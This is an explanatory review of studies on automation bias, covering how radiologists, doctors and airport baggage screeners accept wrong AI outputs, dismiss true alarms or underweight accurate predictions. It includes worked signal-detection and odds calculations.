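Alberdi and colleagues suggest another route to the same error. A reader may see a doubtful spot but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. She has searched the image properly but now demands stronger evidence before she recalls the patient. They call this a "raised diagnostic threshold". It would explain why readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every kind. Readers also have a sensible reason to be stricter about unmarked spots, since the extra recalls prompted by the software could otherwise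 overwhelm a screening service. If this is the main cause of the error, longer searches will do little good, because readers have already found the tumour.

Other errors seem to come from a lack of effort. People may do less when they know a computer is also monitoring the task, just as people often do less when working in a group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who check less, for example by looking up fewer drug references, make more errors by following wrong advice. But some participants in this research opened enough information to see that the system was wrong and followed its advice anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The paper also warns that people become more prone to automation bias as systems become more accurate, so they may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

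### Wrong answers on the screen

Commission errors may also involve anchoring, in which a person's judgment stays close to the first answer they see. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

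| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases the AI had labelled wrongly. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

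These figures don't measure over-reliance directly. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment had no condition without AI, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. For example, if they would have rated 60% of the images correctly without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they perform with a real product.

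In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their intensive care study, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten historical cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both. The researchers scored them on how well their ratings separated the emergencies from the other cases.

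Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% means that participants could no longer tell emergencies from other cases, and a larger loss means that they worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

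This is stronger evidence of over-reliance than the mammogram ratings, because the AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. The researchers' later analyses suggest that its predictions changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants had not stopped trying or consciously handed the decision to the AI. However, the percentages describe the extremes, not the average effect of using the tool. One strongly misleading prediction would cancel the benefit of roughly two very good ones, so the overall effect depends on how often the tool misleads people.

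Doctors trained to use AI can still accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors whose recommendations contained no errors.

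If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the doctors' accuracy on those cases was about 62%, so they resisted or never saw many of the errors. The comparison group received correct advice, so this trial, like the one on mammogram ratings, can't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have alone.

### Do explanations expose wrong answers?

Experiments have given limited support to the idea that people might notice an AI's bad reasons if they could see why it gave its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of the human-AI team.

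Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a standard AI and one they had made systematically biased, each with and without explanations. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time, McKnight's Senior Living reports. The standard AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

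People can also react strongly to an explanation without learning much from it. Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl had an AI read short biographies and predict whether each person was a teacher or a professor. The explanations highlighted the words behind each prediction, some relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others indicating gender, such as "he" or "she". Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. Participants were justified in objecting when the AI relied on the word "she" to predict that someone was a teacher, but the prediction could still be correct.

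Language models can write out their reasons, which might give an expert more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

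The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in each format and how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched its first choice. The ranges cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
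|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their results support this only in comparison with the list, which may have led radiologists to overlook diagnoses that weren't on it. Radiologists who saw only one diagnosis accepted wrong answers about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning's advantage over a single diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it gave its reasoning.

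The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That restriction excluded some of the cases where the format could have mattered most. The figures for wrong answers also come from only four cases for the reasoning, five for the single diagnosis and seven for the list. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

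### Both faults in the same person

The radiologists who saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 followed at least a quarter of its wrong answers and failed to adopt 10% to 19% of its right ones. Anyone who can't reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones will make both kinds of mistake.

Raising or lowering trust in the AI across all cases reduces one fault but increases the other. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of the supervisor whose AI is right in 930 of 1,000 cases. The first row gives her results so far, and the other rows show what might happen if she changed her habits. The percentages are invented.

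| Supervisor's habits | Unnecessary overrides | Corrective overrides | Wrong outputs accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: overrides 5% of right outputs, 40% of wrong | 46.5 | 28 | 42 | 91.2% |
| Less trust in every output: 10% and 60% | 93 | 42 | 28 | 87.9% |
| More trust in every output: 2% and 20% | 18.6 | 14 | 56 | 92.5% |
| Better at telling them apart: 3% and 60% | 27.9 | 42 | 28 | 94.4% |

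A warning about automation bias might move her from the first row to the second. She would accept a third fewer errors, but team accuracy would fall by more than three points. A hospital that counted only accepted errors would still call the warning a success. Reassuring her about the AI's accuracy might move her to the third row, where she makes fewer unnecessary overrides but accepts more errors. In this example, she passes the break-even ratio and exceeds the AI's own 93% accuracy only in the last row.

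Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has a similar drawback. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* recommends this to trainee radiologists as the easiest protection against anchoring. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and made little difference afterwards. Doctors who have already settled on a diagnosis may be less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but also less likely to let it correct their own.

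Supervisors need a reason to doubt some outputs more than others. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports an attempt to provide one. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. To address general trust in ChatGPT, the researchers showed doctors in the treatment group its accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, these doctors also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families.

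These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so their separate contributions are unknown, but only the traffic light could help a doctor tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The light is also an AI output and can be wrong. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green, and the doctor will have a second reason to accept the wrong diagnosis.

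## Ignored alarms in baggage screening

In the mammography experiments, readers often missed tumours that the software had not marked. Airport screeners also miss bombs that their software does not flag, but research on screeners has focused on the opposite error, dismissing true alarms.

### The screener and the explosives detector

Baggage screeners search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs, and many airports allow them at most 15 seconds per image. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually connected by wires. Trained screeners recognise these parts well. An explosive without the other parts is much harder to spot because it often looks like a harmless lump of organic matter. It is still dangerous, since a passenger could add the rest after the checkpoint.

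An explosives detection system analyses the same image and draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes two ways of using it. In most countries, a bag that sets off the alarm goes straight to secondary search, where another officer tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. Other countries use the AI-as-advisor arrangement, in which the screener looks at the framed area and decides whether the alarm is right. They do this because the detectors raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, and sending all of those to secondary search would slow the queues.

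Real bombs hardly ever appear in passengers' bags, so airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images. This raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%, and explosives, including those from covert tests, appear in about 1–2%. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the projected images also give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. But the screeners in their study judged that 34% of these images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

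### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

As in the Norwegian mammography data, most alarms are false because targets are rare. Suppose a detector marks 86% of the bags that contain explosives and 20% of those that don't. The table shows the results for 10,000 bags.

| Bags with explosives | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 1,980 | 4.2% |
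| 2% | 172 | 1,960 | 8.1% |
| 9% | 774 | 1,820 | 29.8% |

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a bag contains explosives by 4.3 (86 / 20), whatever the prevalence. But nearly 19% of bags would have to contain explosives for most alarms to be correct, and almost all the explosives at a checkpoint are simulated. If one bag in a million contained a real bomb, a screener would see about 230,000 alarms for every real bomb the detector caught.

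### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect how many bombs a person or machine finds. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell bags with a bomb from bags without one. The *response criterion* is how much evidence the person or machine needs before reporting a bomb. The theory assumes each image produces some amount of evidence, which is higher on average when a bomb is present. The amounts for bags with and without bombs overlap, so any cutoff will produce some misses and some false alarms.

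If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the usual measures are

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means a reluctance to say "yes". The detector in the table has a d′ of 1.92 and a criterion of −0.12. A detector with 60% hits and 5% false alarms looks much worse at finding bombs, but its d′ is 1.90. It is almost equally good at telling the bags apart and simply has a stricter criterion, at 0.70.

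People also become stricter about saying "yes" when targets are rare. Screeners then find a smaller share of the targets, a *low-prevalence effect* that Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute to a shift in the tendency to respond. Such a shift can be sensible. According to *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table*, someone who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should say "yes" only if the evidence is at least (1 − p) / p times as likely with a target as without one, where p is the prevalence. That ratio is 1 when half the bags contain a target and 49 when 2% do.

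For a screener with a d′ of 2, the best criterion then moves from 0 to about 1.95. Her hit rate falls from 84% to 17%, so she misses five targets in six, and her false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 0.2%. She makes fewer errors overall, although her ability to tell the bags apart hasn't changed. This calculation assumes that missing a bomb is no worse than searching a harmless bag, which is its weak point.

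### What 122 screeners did with three detectors

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 professional screeners on a simulator in which the threats were guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. Each screener worked with one of three detector settings. The first resembled the machines then in use, and the second had a stricter criterion. The third imitated an airport that switches the detector on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk. Compliance here is the share of all alarms, true and false, on which the screener reported a threat.

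| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Compliance closely followed the positive predictive value. In the third setting, the detector raised false alarms on only 5% of harmless bags, as it did in the strict setting, but screeners complied about as rarely as those whose detector raised false alarms on 20%. The share of alarms that were false seems to have mattered more than how often false alarms occurred.

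The standard detector marked 86% of bare explosives, but screeners dismissed about half of these correct alarms. Even if they had found every bare explosive the detector missed, they would have caught only about 57% of the total. With the strict detector, screeners also found fewer bare explosives than the detector marked.

Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs across the three settings, far more than the two detectors with lower hit rates marked. Screeners were also more confident about complete bombs and complied more often with alarms that marked them.

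The screeners' overrides also did a lot of good by clearing most of the standard detector's false alarms. As a result, these screeners sent about the same share of harmless bags to be searched as screeners with the other two detectors, and only a slightly larger share than screeners without a detector. They complied more often with true alarms than with false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random.

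### Bombs hidden in electronics

A second experiment by the same team gives enough detail to compare the losses with the gains. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli (who also publishes as Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested how well 100 screeners detected bombs built into laptops and other devices, such as speakerphones and kettles. One group had no detector. The other two had one with a 75% hit rate and a 9% false-alarm rate, and saw the devices either in separate trays or inside packed bags.

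| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |

At these rates, the screeners found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, while obeying every alarm would have caught 75%. Besides dismissing true alarms, they missed most of the bombs the detector had left unmarked. They still did better than the group without a detector on bombs in trays.

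Each screener saw 12 true alarms and 34 false ones. When the devices were inside bags, this works out to an average of 6.5 true alarms overridden wrongly and 31 false alarms overridden correctly. That is a good record on accuracy alone, but each true alarm overridden let a bomb through.

### Crying wolf, or failing to see the wolf

The researchers interpret the dismissed alarms as a *cry-wolf effect*, in which people stop responding to alarms after many false ones. The link between compliance and positive predictive value fits this explanation, as does an earlier study by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), in which screeners using older single-view machines also ignored many true alarms on bare explosives.

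But a history of false alarms can't be the whole explanation. In the 2022 experiment, the detector had the same error rates for both groups, yet screeners dismissed more true alarms when the bombs were inside packed bags. In the 2020 experiment, they dismissed more when the explosive was bare. A screener who sees what appears to be a harmless object inside the red frame has a reason to clear the bag regardless of earlier alarms. False alarms may make screeners want more evidence before they trust an alarm, and they may not find it when a bomb is well hidden.

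Huegli and colleagues call the effect they found moderate rather than extreme, since screeners still complied more with true alarms than with false ones. They also found no significant relationship between how much screeners said they trusted the detector and their compliance. A general loss of trust, such as people may show after seeing an AI make an obvious error, is therefore a less convincing explanation for the effect.

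When bombs are easier to recognise and more of the alarms are true, screeners can outperform the detector. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 99 screeners looking for complete bombs that were not built into electronics. The detector marked 75% of the bombs, and 48 of its 80 alarms were correct. Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, including most of those the detector missed. The experiment changed both the bombs and the share of true alarms, so it can't show which mattered more.

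### Deferring half the time

Researchers can also judge how well people use an aid by comparing their performance with statistical models of how they might use it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) reports three experiments in which people looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid displayed a short text saying whether a knife was present. The experiments varied when the text appeared, how certain participants could be about what the knife looked like, and how often a knife was present.

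Performance was similar in all three and came closest to the least efficient model the researchers considered, in which a person defers to the aid half the time. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) had earlier compared people with seven such models on a more abstract task, and people used the aid considerably better there than in the baggage task.

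The table applies five models to a hypothetical participant who is right on 80% of images when working alone. It assumes that half the images contain a knife, that the person and the aid each make as many misses as false alarms, and that their errors are independent.

| Model | What the person does | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full integration | Combines her own evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the more reliable source | 95.5% |
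| Contingent cutoff | Requires less evidence to say "yes" after the aid reports a knife, and more after it reports none | 93.9% |
| Better partner decides | Always adopts the aid's answer | 93.0% |
| Probability matching | Adopts the aid's answer on a random 93% of images and uses her own on the rest | 92.1% |
| Coin flip | Adopts the aid's answer on a random half of images and uses her own on the rest | 86.5% |

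Full integration was impossible in the baggage experiments because the aid reported only yes or no, not the strength of its evidence. With such an aid, the best this participant could do is use the contingent cutoff, which would improve on the aid's own accuracy by less than a percentage point. The coin-flip model predicts that the team will be more accurate than the person alone but much less accurate than the aid alone. Under that model, she overrides 40% of the aid's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of four. She would need a ratio of 13.3 to match the aid's accuracy.

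The coin-flip model can fit well even if people aren't choosing at random. They could be using the contingent cutoff but adjusting it too little. If the invented participant moved her cutoff only about a fifth as far as she should, she would also be right on about 86.5% of images. The remedy depends on which is happening, because a person who defers at random needs a reason to defer more often, while one who adjusts too little already uses the aid on every image and needs to give it more weight.

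Automated aids can also fail to improve people's performance, or even make it worse. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's ability to detect signals, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that novices did worse overall with an 85%-reliable aid than without it. In Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), an aid for finding guns and knives helped students but not certified screeners, who followed its advice more often but had less to gain because they were already better at the task.

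### Is it irrational to ignore most alarms?

Hügli's screeners acted on 28% of alarms when 30% were true. This looks like probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as they are right. Matching would be a poor strategy if the screeners chose which alarms to act on at random. If 30 of 100 alarms are true, acting on a random 30 gives the right decision on about 58 bags. Dismissing every alarm would be more accurate, with 70 right decisions, and acting on every alarm would be safer, because it would catch all 30 threats.

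However, a perfect screener would also act on exactly 30% of these alarms, because she would act only on the true ones. A compliance rate that matches the positive predictive value therefore doesn't prove that screeners are irrational. The quality of their decisions depends on which alarms they act on, and the screeners in these experiments chose better than chance but not perfectly.

It also matters how bad a miss is. A screener should send a bag to be searched if the probability that it contains a bomb is greater than

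cost of a search / (cost of a search + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary search, this threshold is about 0.1%. In an experiment where 30% of alarms are true, the screener could justify dismissing an alarm only if what she saw in the image lowered the odds of a bomb by a factor of more than 400. She could hardly be that confident after seeing an ambiguous lump of organic matter, so dismissing half of the true alarms on bare explosives would be a serious mistake.

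In real traffic, the calculation is less one-sided. If one bag in a million held a bomb, obeying every alarm from the standard detector would mean about 230,000 searches for each bomb it marked. To justify them, missing a bomb would have to be roughly 230,000 times as bad as searching a bag, which may well be true on an airliner. At an assumed two minutes each, the searches would take about 7,700 hours, or some four years of one officer's working time. Most people would presumably accept that to save a plane full of passengers. But the answer depends on how rare bombs are, which nobody knows precisely.

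Screeners themselves have an incentive to dismiss alarms, because they see the queues that their searches create and will almost certainly never encounter a real bomb. Projected images partly correct this, because many airports require screeners who miss too many of them to retrain. In a simulator, a missed bomb harms nobody. Screeners might take more care over alarms at work than they did in these experiments, or they might take less because true alarms are even rarer there.

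### Searching every alarmed bag

The researchers recommend that screeners no longer decide which alarms to act on. Hügli and colleagues call for clear instructions on how to respond whenever the positive predictive value is below 50%, and CASRA specifies that every alarmed bag should go to secondary search. The machine could achieve the same result by diverting the bags automatically. At a checkpoint where 1–2% of images contain explosives, the rule would apply to every detector discussed so far, because even the strict one would have a positive predictive value of only 11% to 20%.

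The main objection to the rule is the number of searches it requires. CASRA considers searching 20% of bags impractical, but cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could handle alarms on about 5% of bags without extra staff. The rule is therefore easiest to apply with a strict detector, which raises fewer alarms but misses more explosives. Even so, following the rule with this detector might catch about as many explosives as letting screeners resolve the standard detector's alarms. The strict detector marks 60% of explosives, whereas screeners with the standard detector could have found at most about 57% of the bare ones.

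Based on the 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues make a similar recommendation for electronics. They compared four procedures, in which passengers either took devices out of their bags or left them in, and screeners either resolved alarms on the screen or sent every alarmed bag to be searched. They favour leaving devices in, which speeds up the queue, and searching every alarmed bag.

In the 2025 experiment, some of the explosives detector's false alarms were "miscues", which marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners whose detector produced miscues missed about eight percentage points more of the knives, possibly because they stopped searching after dealing with the red frame. The rule of opening every alarmed bag would also give an officer another chance to find the knife.

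A fixed rule for alarms doesn't help with bags that set off no alarm. Screeners would still have to inspect every image for guns, knives and the bombs that the detector misses, and in the 2022 experiment they found few of those bombs. The evidence for the rule is also indirect, because neither the 2020 nor the 2022 experiment had a group of screeners follow it. The rule leaves the final decision with a person, who can test or open the bag instead of judging an image. But that person will also rarely find anything, and neither experiment measured how carefully people search under those conditions.

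### Better scanners and different alarms

Computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of the bag, should make the rule easier to follow. Huegli and colleagues expect detectors using these scanners to reach hit rates of at least 80% with false alarms on at most 5% of bags. The forecast of less than 5% comes from conversations with airports and manufacturers in early 2020, and the 2025 paper still says that such detectors "could soon" achieve that rate.

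Even with these detectors, most alarms would be false. With 80% hits and 5% false alarms, the positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are correct, is 14% if explosives appear in 1% of images and 25% if they appear in 2%. For half of alarms to be correct at 1% prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. If compliance continues to follow the positive predictive value, screeners will dismiss fewer alarms as scanners improve, but they will still dismiss some.

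Airports are also adding software that detects prohibited items other than explosives. FHNW's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient airport security checks* describes research by Sterchi, Schwaninger and their team to support the introduction of these systems in Switzerland, including studies of how screeners work with them. Huegli and colleagues think airports could reasonably search every bag that sets off either kind of alarm. But two detectors with 5% false-alarm rates could together flag nearly 10% of harmless bags, about twice the share in the simulations that CASRA cites.

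Changing how the alarm looks or what information it gives the screener has had less success. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley displayed an aid's judgments in different ways, but people used the aid no better. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues told half of their 120 students why the detector might mistake a harmless object for a weapon. These students took longer to examine the images and were no better at finding weapons.

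A system can also show how confident it is, so that people can take its strongest alarms more seriously. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared a plain "danger" or "safe" message with a version that added two less certain messages, "warning" and "possible safe". With a 90%-reliable system, students who saw the plain messages did about 11% better than the system alone. With all four messages, students did worse than the system, averaging a d′ of 1.87 compared with 2.56 for the system.

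The last result seems to contradict the shortfall that Boskemper and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence. Zhou had only six students at each level of reliability, and excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, assuming he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. People in the larger baggage experiments also did worse than the aid, so excluding him may have removed the same effect from Zhou's results.

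## How doctors weigh the AI's answer against their own

Many medical systems report a probability, so a doctor can move her own estimate part of the way towards it, whereas an airport screener can only follow or override a detector that either raises an alarm or stays silent. If the doctor thinks a patient has a 25% chance of pneumonia and the AI reports 60%, she might settle on 40%. How far she should move depends on how accurate the AI is and on how much of its evidence she has already used.

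### A more accurate reader that did not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions. Most of them worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history (vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes), or with both. For each medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

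The AI used only the X-ray. It was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest images, so its scores are no guide to how well AI reads X-rays today. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how experts respond to an AI that is better than most of them.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist only for some patients. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared every answer with a diagnostic standard set by five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. They counted a condition as present if the average of the radiologists' probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this panel, which could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers kept only the cases where the panel's answer was clear.

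The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined its predictions with the radiologists' judgments was more accurate than 86% of them, so using both could improve accuracy. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not bring the radiologists any closer, on average, to the diagnostic standard. Seeing the patient's clinical history brought them 4% closer, which suggests that radiologists can use helpful information that an image-only AI lacks.

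On average, the gains and losses from seeing the AI's prediction cancel out. Radiologists who saw it did better than those who didn't when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. (Too few predictions were above 80% to judge those.) The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that the condition was absent.

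Extra information can't hurt a perfect reasoner on average, because she can always ignore it. The losses must therefore come from how the radiologists used the AI's predictions. Simple distrust doesn't obviously explain the losses, since all the radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

### Two opinions and two weights

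The correct way to combine two opinions is easiest to see in odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For example, the airport detector's alarm multiplied the odds of explosives by 4.3.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a doctor's final belief with a formula adapted from the economist David Grether:

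log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(AI's likelihood ratio).

A doctor's own odds are what she believes before she sees the AI's prediction. The weight *d* applies to her own judgment and *b* to the AI's. A perfect reasoner sets both to 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the doctor gives the AI too little weight relative to her own judgment, which is called *automation neglect*. If *b* is larger, she gives the AI too much.

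The doctor can also misjudge the likelihood ratio, which should reflect only what the AI's prediction adds to what she already knows. If she and the AI have both looked at the same X-ray, she has already counted some of the AI's evidence. A doctor who treats the prediction as independent evidence shows *signal dependence neglect*, which other researchers call correlation neglect.

### One shadow, counted twice

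Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Her odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, so it also reports 25%.

The AI's prediction adds no new information, so she should stay at 25%. But 25% is well above the usual 10%, and if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will multiply her odds by three again. That brings them to 9 to 9, or 50%, which is double her original estimate even though the AI agreed with it exactly.

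This can change her decision. The typical radiologist in the experiment behaved as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed condition, which makes follow-up tests worthwhile when the probability of disease is above one in three. She would rightly order no tests at 25%, but she orders them at 50%. Among 100 such patients, 25 have pneumonia, and without the AI she would miss all of them. With the AI, she tests all 100 and causes 75 false alarms, which do as much harm as 37.5 misses, so her decisions for these patients are 50% more harmful.

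Giving the AI too little weight cannot, on its own, make the radiologist's decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose instead that the AI has found a second sign, which she overlooked and which is six times as common in patients with pneumonia. Her own odds are 1 to 3, so the correct odds are now 6 to 3, or 67%. If she gives the AI half the weight it deserves, she multiplies her odds by the square root of six and reaches 45%. That is too low but still above the one-in-three threshold, so she correctly orders the follow-up. If she gives it only a tenth of the weight, she reaches 28.5% and does nothing, as she would have done without the AI.

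The same reasoning works for any numbers. A doctor who only underweights the AI always ends up with an estimate between her original one and the correct one. If this partial shift moves her estimate across the threshold for action, the full shift would too. So whenever the AI changes her decision, she makes the same decision as a perfect reasoner. She loses some of the AI's benefit but never does worse, on average, than she would alone. This assumes that she weighs her own evidence correctly.

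Double counting has no such guarantee, and it can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the shadow looks worse to her and she puts pneumonia at 50%, while the AI reports 25% for the same shadow. If she treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, she raises her estimate to 75%, because 25% is still above the usual 10%. But a lower estimate based on the same shadow is, if anything, a reason to lower hers.

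### What the radiologists did with the predictions

To estimate the two weights, the researchers needed to know how much each radiologist should have changed their estimate after seeing the AI's prediction. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the diagnostic standard from the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's, and compared its answers with what the radiologists reported after seeing the AI's prediction. The best-fitting version of the formula included both errors. Radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own reading, and gave them a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own judgment.

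Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the judgments by what would happen to someone who took the AI's prediction as independent evidence.

| The AI's prediction, taken as independent evidence | Share of judgments | Effect of seeing the AI on the average distance from the diagnostic standard |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is no stronger than it should be | 25% | 9.5 percentage points closer |
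| Points the right way but is too strong | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

Gains in a quarter of the judgments thus roughly cancelled losses in the other three-quarters. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI would have improved in all three rows, so this pattern is the best evidence for double counting. Radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of lawsuits makes radiologists raise their estimates but never lower them.

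The evidence that radiologists count the same shadow twice is indirect, since nobody observed them doing it. The estimates assume that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture everything she saw in the image that the AI might also have seen, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The weights also describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

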